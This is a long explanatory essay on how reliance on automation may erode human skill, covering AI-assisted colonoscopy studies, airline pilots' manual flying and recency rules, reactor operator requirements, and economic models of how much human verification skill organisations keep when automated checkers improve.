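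Switching the AI on did not clearly bring the detection rate back to its old level either. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. A trial in these clinics would have compared 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it and shown a gain, although the doctors had found more adenomas before they had AI. Zhou replies that this is hard to establish without checking, for each trial, whether the doctors working without AI had already been using it. A less alarming possible explanation for the 25.3% is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

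### Whether the patients had changed

The patients may have differed between the study's two periods. Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks into the second period. The clinics used the free capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues list this among their study's limitations.

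The later patients were also somewhat younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Men have more adenomas, so that change should have raised the detection rate. The lower age should have reduced it, but can't explain much of the fall. Doctors found adenomas in about 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by almost 30 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out. The clinics had not noted the reason for the examination in 37% of cases, and Zhou thinks the adjustment probably didn't remove all the differences between the groups. She also found it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients.

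The clinics also did not record withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the colon while withdrawing the scope. Even skilled doctors find less when they hurry. Without these times, nobody can tell whether the Polish doctors looked less carefully or just for less time.

The small number of doctors is a further weakness. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. On those figures, about two-thirds of the decline came from five people. Their starting rate was unusually high, and unusually high rates tend to fall back on their own (regression to the mean). Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the two clinics that started with the highest rates and declined the most.

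The study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which was similar to the drop in the detection rate and just missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at about six per 100 examinations, and the doctors found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight after. These counts are too small to be very reassuring, since the confidence interval for advanced adenomas includes a fall of almost half. Still, any real decline may have been mostly in small adenomas, which matter less to patients.

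Several letters to the journal discussed the Polish study's findings, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) that has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori described their own work as generating a hypothesis and called for better studies "to determine whether this effect is genuine".

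### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the doctors got worse at working without AI, they may not have lost any skill. Deskilling comes from lack of practice, but after the AI arrived, these doctors still did almost half of the examinations in the study without it. A skill built over decades is unlikely to fade in three months with that much practice. Accountants in a 2018 study forgot how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, but only after an automated system had done the work for more than a decade.

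Budzyń and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to attitude. They suggest that people who get used to relying on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite one experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI. Neither experiment followed doctors over months of use, but both show how detection could fall without any loss of knowledge.

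Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots polyps, a doctor may focus less on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the colon or deciding what to do about a polyp. They consider this shift harmless as long as the hospital preserves the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. The distinction is sensible, but they offer no measurements showing that the Polish doctors had improved at anything else.

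The explanations call for different remedies. A doctor who has stopped trying may recover after one frank conversation about the figures, while a doctor who has lost the skill needs retraining. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would go through periods with and without exposure to AI in random order. A drawback is that a skill lost in one period might still be missing in the next. A trial could avoid this, and separate the possible causes, as follows:

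1. Researchers randomly assign some clinics to introduce AI and others to wait. A change in the season or in the waiting list then affects both groups.
2. All the doctors do some examinations without AI before and after, and the clinics record withdrawal times.
3. On those days, a second doctor re-examines a sample of patients straight away. This shows how many adenomas the first doctor missed, however many the patients had.
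4. The doctors also search recorded colonoscopies for known polyps, in a test they know to be a test. Someone who does well here but badly in the clinic still has the skill.

### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did part of this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, which a doctor can record without waiting for the laboratory, rather than adenomas. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

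| Doctors | What they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Adenoma of any size | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegians were about as good after using AI as before. The odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which is consistent with a change between a fall of about five points and a rise of about two. This is good evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss is still possible. Three of the six got worse and three got better, as one would expect from chance.

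Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies tested different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A decline that appears while doctors use AI and disappears after they stop would fit both results, and would suggest reduced effort more than lost skill. The Norwegians may also have paid the AI too little attention to become dependent on it, since it did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. The trial did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in detection confined to those.

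In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years after their hospital introduced AI. Detection in examinations without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years whether or not they use AI.

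*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that the Japanese doctors found more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in examinations without AI. It suggests a different problem, that AI distracts doctors with trivial polyps. Chance is an unlikely explanation, as the letter says, but the study was observational. Cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps, so the patients examined without AI may have been sicker, even though the groups appeared well matched. If the letter is right, the harm occurs while the AI is on, and practising without it would not necessarily help.

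Evidence from the rest of medicine is thinner. Sánchez reviewed diagnosis in general and found only one study that directly tested whether doctors kept their skill after using AI, the Polish one. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* is an international survey of how specialists in lung procedures perceive the risk, and it did not measure their performance. In an American survey reported by Scientific American in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

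### Trainees who never learn the skill

The Polish doctors had learned to find polyps long before they used AI, but a trainee who starts with AI may never learn to. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, a report from the Association of American Medical Colleges' AAMCNews, Fares Alahdab of the University of Missouri says that people develop a skill by struggling with a task and may not develop it if AI removes the struggle.

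In a letter, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the AI's boxes instead of polyps. This would matter most for sessile serrated lesions, a type of polyp that looks quite different from an ordinary adenoma. AI has done much less to help doctors find these lesions, so detection depends mainly on the doctor's own eye. The Polish study did not include them in its detection rate. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that any deskilling might be worse for these lesions, but no trial has tested this.

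The less experienced Norwegian doctors come closest to a test. With AI they found polyps in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%, but most of that gain disappeared when they stopped using it, after adjusting for differences between doctors. So the AI improved their results while they used it, but they learned little from it. Their unaided detection did not measurably worsen either, but three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, too few to show a modest change.

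These doctors had also each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they were not beginners. Comparing trainees with their earlier selves can hide a loss. About 17 months passed between the first and last periods, long enough for a trainee to improve with ordinary practice, so trainees held back by AI might have shown no change. A better trial would randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI and then test them all without it, much as researchers at Anthropic did with programmers.

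It is unclear which doctors AI helps most. AAMCNews cites a Danish study in which AI raised the detection rate of experienced endoscopists by more than 12% but did not significantly help inexperienced ones, the opposite of the pattern in Norway.

Some teachers are already acting on the limited evidence available. At the University of Missouri, students may have to separate the accurate parts of an AI's output from the invented parts. Rohini Ganjoo at George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed. Youngjin Cho at the University of Georgia has written guidance telling students to use their own brain before checking with AI. For endoscopy, Levartovsky and Kopylov want regular sessions without AI, formal tests of competence and separate teaching on serrated lesions.

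### What hospital leaders disagree about

In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues ask hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and to audit separately how doctors perform with and without AI. One of the signatories, Stefan Sleijfer, sits on the executive board of the Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam. At a health summit in New York, Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", and that hospitals have to work out which skills their clinicians need to retain (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

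Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and senior executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalled that when young surgeons began to train in keyhole and robotic surgery, he worried they would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can now handle many of those complications with the newer techniques.

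Chehade's example is a good argument against protecting every old skill. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told AAMCNews much the same about reading maps, which he can no longer do and does not miss. But the comparison with open surgery has limits. It is one surgeon's recollection, and it leaves out the patients who needed open surgery before the technology caught up. A surgeon also usually knows when a complication has occurred, whereas if both the AI and the doctor miss a polyp, neither the doctor nor the patient finds out, perhaps for years. Finding polyps by eye is also how doctors routinely check the AI, while open surgery was a backup for when the new method failed.

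Chehade could still be right about colonoscopy. If AI came to find every type of polyp more reliably than doctors, and clinics could postpone examinations whenever it failed, unaided detection would matter much less. The results from Stanford and Norway suggest that the systems tested there were far from that level of reliability.

Protected practice also has a drawback if the AI works. If the AI raises detection by eight percentage points, as in the trials Zhou cites, and a doctor works without it one day in ten, about eight in every 1,000 of that doctor's patients would leave with adenomas that the AI would have helped to find. Simulation avoids this problem, and the problem doesn't arise in clinics where the AI doesn't improve detection.

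The Polish study also casts doubt on whether days without AI are enough. Its clinics in effect already had them, because the trial switched the AI off on certain dates. If the decline was real, it happened despite regular practice without AI. Doctors may also need feedback on how well they do alone. Wachter suggests that the AI itself could periodically test or coach its users, and he points to the simulator tests that airline pilots must pass.

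### What hospitals have put in place

In October, Diaz (2026) reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. The most definite rule is at the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York, where chief medical and information officer Sam Amirfar requires staff to be able to do a task themselves before they use AI for it, whether they are new or have decades of experience (DistilINFO, *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*). He compares this to his children learning multiplication before they get a calculator.

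That rule is aimed at people who never learned the skill. Unless the hospital checked again later, it would do little for the Polish doctors, who would all have met its condition when the AI arrived. Banner Health, another American hospital system, also concentrates on learners. It scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). European endoscopists have a new curriculum for using AI safely, but while such guidance was being prepared, Levartovsky and Kopylov noted that it had little evidence to build on. Mori told Scientific American in June that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

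Endoscopy units could detect the problem with tools they already have. Zhou's unit at Stanford regularly reports each doctor's detection rates and withdrawal times, and works with doctors whose rates are low. A hospital that uses AI could do the same and count examinations done without it separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, it would need roughly 800 examinations without AI from before AI was introduced and 800 from after. The Polish doctors averaged 34 each in the three months after AI was introduced, so a hospital would have to pool many doctors' results, or wait years to learn whether any one doctor's rate had fallen.

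## Pilots and reactor operators: practice required by rule

A hospital may need years of results to learn that one doctor's unaided detection has declined. Pilots and reactor operators who have not done the job recently must stop until they have practised again, however experienced they are and even if there is no evidence that their skills have declined. American rules measure recent practice by takeoffs and landings for airline pilots and by shifts for reactor operators. Simulator studies suggest that the pilots' rule protects only some of the skills a pilot needs when the automation fails.

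### What pilots forget

Pilots flying without automation need hand-eye skills to read the instruments and move the controls. They also need cognitive skills to keep track of where the aircraft is, remember what comes next and recognise a faulty instrument. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1971 experiment in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures and picturing the aircraft's position, got much worse.

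Airline pilots still fly, but automation now does much of their work. Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots followed a programmed route on autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), then by hand without it. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 8% of occasions on autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% by hand without it, differences that could be due to chance. They left the assigned course once in 144 attempts. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised without the flight director, so these skills had lasted with very little practice.

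The pilots' navigation skills had not lasted as well. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the route, and asked the pilots to use radio beacons instead. All 16 had learned to do this in their early training, but none still practised it. Nearly all of them could tune and reach a beacon, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misplaced the point where they had to break off the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no significant navigation error.

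The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would normally have warned the crew.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
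| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed the faults, as the 737 MAX crews had, but they found it harder to work out what to do. When the airspeed reading was false, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

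About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots may keep their cognitive skills by closely following what the automation is doing. But the study tested only 16 pilots, and the weaker ones may simply have been more distractible. It had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. The copilot in the study carried out orders but offered no advice, and a real copilot would have caught some of the mistakes.

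### Recent practice and total experience

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested hand-eye skill on a larger group by having 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand, without a flight director. They compared short-haul with long-haul crews and captains with first officers. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school. The pilots were a random sample, which matters because good pilots may be more willing to volunteer. They all worked for one European airline, according to a follow-up study, *Stirring the Pot*.

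Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) showed how large the difference can be in an earlier experiment, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. They disabled the autopilot shortly before landing and measured how far each pilot strayed from the approach path.

| | 27 long-haul captains | 30 short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
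| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Strayed beyond licence-test limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains had over four times the experience but did worse. They were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, and their latest simulator sessions had dealt more with decisions than with hand flying. The 2016 study included long-haul first officers and short-haul captains, which better separated the effect of practice from those of age and rank.

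These results look worse than Casner's, partly because the standards differed. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course on the approach only when the needle reached the end of its scale. The European limit was one dot, about half that distance on most displays, so a rusty pilot could pass Casner's test and fail the European one.

### Advice to fly by hand

American regulators responded first with advice. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert to airlines, reported that manual handling errors had increased and warned that continuous use of the autopilot does not reinforce flying skills. The agency encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and to stress manual flying in training.

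Three years after the alert, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA did not know how often airline pilots flew manually, or whether they had done so more often since the alert. Officials estimated that automation was on for 90% of flight time but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. Of nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use "the highest level of automation" and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, though its managers admitted that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

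None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand, and tests did not make up for this. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making an error while being graded. Pilots' own impressions are also a poor guide to their skill. In a 2010 study that the auditors cite, 80% of 30 airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, yet the group's average scores on basic manoeuvres fell below the FAA's standard.

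By then the FAA had written a stricter training rule, which airlines had to follow from 2019. It requires simulator practice in flying departures and arrivals manually, recovering from stalls, and handling a loss of reliable airspeed, the failure that gave Casner's pilots so much trouble. The auditors asked the agency how it knew this would be enough practice, and the agency did not say in its first reply.

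Regulators still only advise on how much pilots should fly by hand with passengers on board. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends practices for manual flying and for monitoring the automation. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European regulator, reports that some European airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. EASA thinks the American guidance allows for extensive manual flight, and wants airlines to assess carefully when to permit it. Practicing on a passenger flight may make that flight less precise, so EASA also asks airlines to watch their flight data for deviations and adjust their policies.

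### Three landings in 90 days

Under *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, a required pilot on an American airliner must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Those made in an approved simulator count. Pilots who fall short must make three more under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument landing to the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot must certify that they are proficient and may require further manoeuvres.

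The American minimum of three landings per 90 days is low. The long-haul captains in the 2014 experiment averaged about ten, and a quarter of them still strayed outside the limits. The rule also doesn't specify how much of each approach the pilot must fly by hand, and a landing gives little practice in diagnosing a false instrument reading. The rule keeps out pilots who have barely flown recently, but other training has to maintain the skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest.

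### Seven shifts a quarter

The rule for nuclear reactor operators requires more. eCFR's *Licenses*, as of August 2026, requires an operator at a power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who misses this must work 40 hours under the direction of a qualified colleague before resuming, including a full tour of the plant and every step of a shift handover. Someone at the plant must also certify that the operator's qualifications are current.

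Most shifts at a power reactor are uneventful, so working them gives operators current knowledge of the plant but little practice in emergencies. Bainbridge's operators used to get that knowledge by coming in early. For emergencies, the regulation relies on training and tests. Every operator must pass an operating test each year and a written examination in each requalification programme, which lasts at most two years. The standard programme requires operators to practise loss of coolant, loss of electrical power and loss of feedwater every year, usually on a simulator. Every two years they must also handle a failed nuclear instrument and a malfunction in an automatic system that controls the reactor's power. The regulator may approve a different programme if the plant derives it systematically from the demands of the job.

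The rule for reactor operators combines recent work, rehearsal of rare failures, a regular test and a supervised return to duty. Airlines have versions of all four, but the audit found that pilots could often leave the autopilot on during the rehearsal and the test. A reactor operator who has to deal with a failed automatic controller can't rely on that controller.

### Three Mile Island and the case for waiting

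Practice can also prepare people to intervene wrongly. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had shut, because it showed the signal sent to the valve and not the valve's position. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began replacing the lost water. Less than three minutes later the operators shut down one of the two pumps and cut back the flow from the other.

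The operators cut back the emergency cooling because an instrument showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and their training had taught them never to let that tank fill up. But water was boiling in the reactor and pushing the level up while the total amount of water fell. About half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

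This was a false override by licensed people who had the time, means and permission to act. More practice of the same kind would only have made them cut the flow sooner. Operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had made the same mistake 18 months earlier, but the reactor was at low power and there was no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors then urged the company to tell operators to leave the pumps running, but no such instruction reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

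Within weeks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told plants of this design to keep the emergency pumps running until specific conditions showed that the core had enough cooling, such as water well below its boiling point. Operators could still stop the pumps, but no longer because of a single reading. American design standards also require that a safety system complete any protective action it starts. German rules require designs in which nobody has to act for the first 30 minutes, which gives operators time to find out what is happening.

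Such limits make sense when one possible mistake would do much more harm than the other. Running the pumps for too long can overfill the system and damage equipment, but stopping them too early can destroy the core. Restricting action early on, when people know least, lowers f in the override formula, the share of right answers that they reverse. The restriction does harm only if the automatic action is wrong and someone could have recognised that at once. The MAX pilots faced such a case, so a waiting rule suits a reactor's emergency pumps much better than an aircraft's trim.

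### Reactors that need no operator for safety

Some new reactor designs would cool themselves after a fault even if everyone left the control room. The NRC has written a newer licensing framework, Part 53, with such plants in mind. The version it proposed in October 2024 would considerably relax the requirements for their operators. The NRC would not examine and license these operators individually. They would hold a general licence, and the plant's owner would train and test them and run its own programme to keep them proficient, in place of the fixed count of shifts.

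To qualify, a plant would have to meet its safety limits without any human action, and its design would have to prevent human error from defeating its safety functions, as it did at Three Mile Island. Someone would still have to monitor the reactor and be able to shut it down.

The exemption is reasonable if the safety analysis is right, since practicing a skill that cannot affect the plant's safety has little value. But Boeing's analysis of the MAX also looked sound until a sensor failed in a way that nobody had simulated. Well-practiced operators are part of the protection against mistakes in the analysis, so a regulator that relaxes the practice rule should ask for more evidence about the design than it would if the operators were fully trained.

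### Why a better checker can leave a weaker backup

The NRC counts shifts and the FAA counts landings because these are easy to count. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) try to work out how much skill an organisation needs and why it might keep too little. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their model, people check work for errors with the help of an automatic checker, such as software that scans new code for faults before an engineer approves it. The checker sometimes becomes unavailable.

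Three sources of evidence help to reveal an error: what anyone could see without special training (B), the skill of the trained staff (K), and the checker (G). The model adds them up:

d′² = B + K + G

Here d′ is a standard measure of how well someone can tell bad work from good. If the staff wrongly reject 5% of good work, the chance that they catch an error is

detection = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. When the checker fails, G drops to zero. Setting B at 0.25, as Gan and Gan do, the formula gives these results for one extra unit of skill:

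| Checker | Detection with K = 2 | Detection with K = 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (G = 0) | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12.0 points |
| Weak (G = 2.25) | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
| Strong (G = 16) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

The extra skill is very useful without a checker but adds almost nothing when a strong one is working. Gan and Gan write this condition as ∂²m/∂K∂G > 0, where m is the chance of missing an error while the checker works. This means that further skill prevents fewer missed errors as the checker improves. Skill costs money because people need training, and practice takes them away from faster automated work. An organisation that weighs this cost against the benefit will therefore keep less skill when it buys a better checker.

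Gan and Gan illustrate this with three organisations that differ only in their checkers. Each organisation loses 15% of its skill per period unless it replaces what it loses, and interruptions take up a fifth of the time in the long run. The figures below are for an interruption that begins after the checker has worked for a long time.

| Checker | Skill kept (K) | Routine work kept for practice | Detection, checker working | Detection when it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
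|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 5.12 | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0.48 | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

If the organisation uses the best checker, it misses fewer than 1% of errors on an ordinary day but nearly 80% on the first day without the checker. It then starts rebuilding its skill, and most of the gap closes within ten periods. The managers in this example foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error, but they still decide that routine practice isn't worth paying for. They drop practice before training because the first few hours of training are cheaper. Airlines that keep their simulator sessions but discourage hand flying on ordinary flights have made a similar choice.

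In the long run, this organisation still misses fewer errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker, but during interruptions it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an error can do. A low average is enough for a company that can fix faulty invoices later, but not for an airline, where an error can cause a crash. Gan and Gan therefore distinguish minimising the expected cost from requiring a minimum catch rate at all times, such as half of all errors. In their example, that requirement adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one.

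An organisation that bears only part of the harm will keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, detection at the start of an interruption falls from 50% to 23% if the organisation bears 30% of the harm instead of all of it. This supports Pasquale's argument for making vendors and hospitals pay for the damage their systems do. However, the organisations in the table already bear all the harm, and one still ends up with a detection rate of 21.5%.

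Staff can also be stricter temporarily. If the organisation with the best checker lets its staff reject 20% of good work during an interruption, up from 5%, detection on the first day rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra skill. The stricter standard causes delays and needless repairs. If the organisation can safely postpone decisions until the checker works again, it may need little reserve skill.

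### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining takes time, so a promise to retrain doesn't help with the first decisions after a failure. Suppose that staff need a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors, that they lose 10% of their skill each period, and that new training counts only from the fourth period after the checker fails. The existing staff must then cover the decision at the moment of failure and the next three. If they start at exactly 1, they drop to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, and fall short every time after the first. To have 1 left at the last of these decisions, they must start with

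1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

and they then go through 1.235 and 1.111 on the way down to 1. In general, if a share q of the skill survives each period and training takes L periods to count, the organisation needs 1/q^(L−1) times the required level. The reserve grows quickly with the delay. At the same rate of loss, a delay of 12 periods would call for about 3.2 times the required skill. Trainees who will qualify during the gap reduce the amount, and so does any skill that staff regain by working without the checker.

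An organisation could estimate these quantities by planting known errors in work it has verified by other means, then testing its staff with the checker switched off. It would have to count false alarms as well as missed errors. Gan and Gan suggest adopting the structure of the reactor rules, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for those who fall short. They would base the minimum on the detection rate the organisation needs instead of on hours. The tests would have to be large, because a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases is too imprecise to reveal one period's loss of skill.

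### What the model leaves out

All the numbers in the illustration are invented, including the rate at which people lose skill. The main result also depends on people and the checker being substitutes. Some tools make experts more valuable, for example by finding evidence that only an expert can interpret, and a better tool of this kind could justify keeping more skill. Even within the model, people and the checker can stop being substitutes if the checker is weak and staff are allowed to reject less than about 2.3% of good work.

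The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has stopped working. The sepsis model and the Allegheny scores kept producing output, and for some time nobody knew that much of it was wrong. Gan and Gan propose to detect such silent failures by regularly testing the checker on new cases. They also leave out automation bias, so their staff always make full use of the evidence in front of them, unlike the physicians in the wrong-advice experiments. Finally, they assume that errors are no more common during an interruption than at other times. If a software change both disables the checker and introduces new faults, an organisation that minimised its expected cost under this assumption will have kept too small a reserve.

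Nobody has yet tested the central claim, that a better checker leads an organisation to cut practice and that the cut then lowers unaided detection. The Polish colonoscopy study and the research on pilots are relevant to the second half, but neither examined an organisation's choices about practice. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order, testing each team without it at intervals, and randomly assigning extra training to see whether it prevents a decline. If unaided detection did not fall when practice was cut, there would be less reason to worry than the model suggests, at least for that task.

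### Skilled workers who can leave

An organisation's skill in practice belongs to people who can resign, but Gan and Gan treat it as something the organisation owns, apart from some turnover. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how much work to route through its employees when an AI does that work better. Involving them lowers output today but builds the skill the firm will need if the AI fails.

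In this model, a firm whose employees can't leave involves its least skilled people most, because they have the most to learn and are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. If employees can leave, a rival may benefit from skills the first firm paid for. Economists have long expected this to discourage firms from providing general training, and Singh and colleagues prove that it does in their model when workers care little about how much a job teaches them. When workers care a lot, a firm can attract them by offering the chance to learn, especially if it can't compete on pay. It may then invest more, mostly in its best people, which would help it recruit but could leave its weakest employees unprepared to take over.

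The two models also disagree about which improvements in AI endanger skill. Singh and colleagues distinguish how well a system performs when it works from how often it works. In their model, employees matter only as a backup when the system is down, so better performance alone gives the firm no reason to let their skill decline. In Gan and Gan's model, people also contribute while the AI checker is working, so better performance is enough to make their skill less valuable. Gan and Gan's assumption fits a radiologist who reads scans alongside an AI, while Singh and colleagues' assumption fits a remote specialist who helps a driverless car only when it needs guidance.

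If firms do hold back on practice because workers can leave, recency rules have an advantage that neither model includes. They bind every airline, so none can save money on practice and hire pilots whom its competitors kept in practice. Losing trained workers to competitors is probably a smaller problem in nuclear power, where a licence covers only one facility and an operator who moves needs a new one. Software firms have no such rule, and their engineers can take most of what they know about reviewing code to the next employer.

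## Drug-safety alerts: using overrides to improve the system

Rules about recent practice keep people able to correct a machine, but Pasquale also wants experts involved because they can help build a better one. Hospital prescribing software is a good test of this, because doctors constantly override its warnings and the software records what they did. For years hospitals made little use of those records. Then researchers in Boston read the comments doctors had typed while dismissing alerts, and found faults or gaps in more than a quarter of the alert rules in use.

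### From rule to override

Many alerts come from rules that people write by hand. The software displays a message when a patient's record matches the conditions in a rule. One rule at Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group, dealt with digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more toxic when a patient's potassium is low. The rule's designers wanted it to fire if a patient on digoxin had a potassium level below 3.0 or no potassium test in the past 90 days. The message recommended repeating the test and considering extra potassium.

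Some alerts let the doctor keep working, but an interruptive alert requires the doctor to accept or override its suggestion before continuing. The doctor may also pick a reason from a menu or type a short comment. The system stores the response with the date and the rule's number, mainly for audits. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cranky comments* that doctors sometimes write these comments as if to a colleague, although no colleague receives them.

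### How often doctors are right to override

McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, cite studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, mostly warnings about medication. To find out whether an override was right, someone has to read the patient's chart, as Nanji and colleagues did in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Prescribers had overridden just over half of the alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate. That is only slightly above the 50% that must be exceeded for overriding to reduce errors. The rate also varied widely by type of alert, at 92% for allergy warnings but only 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function.

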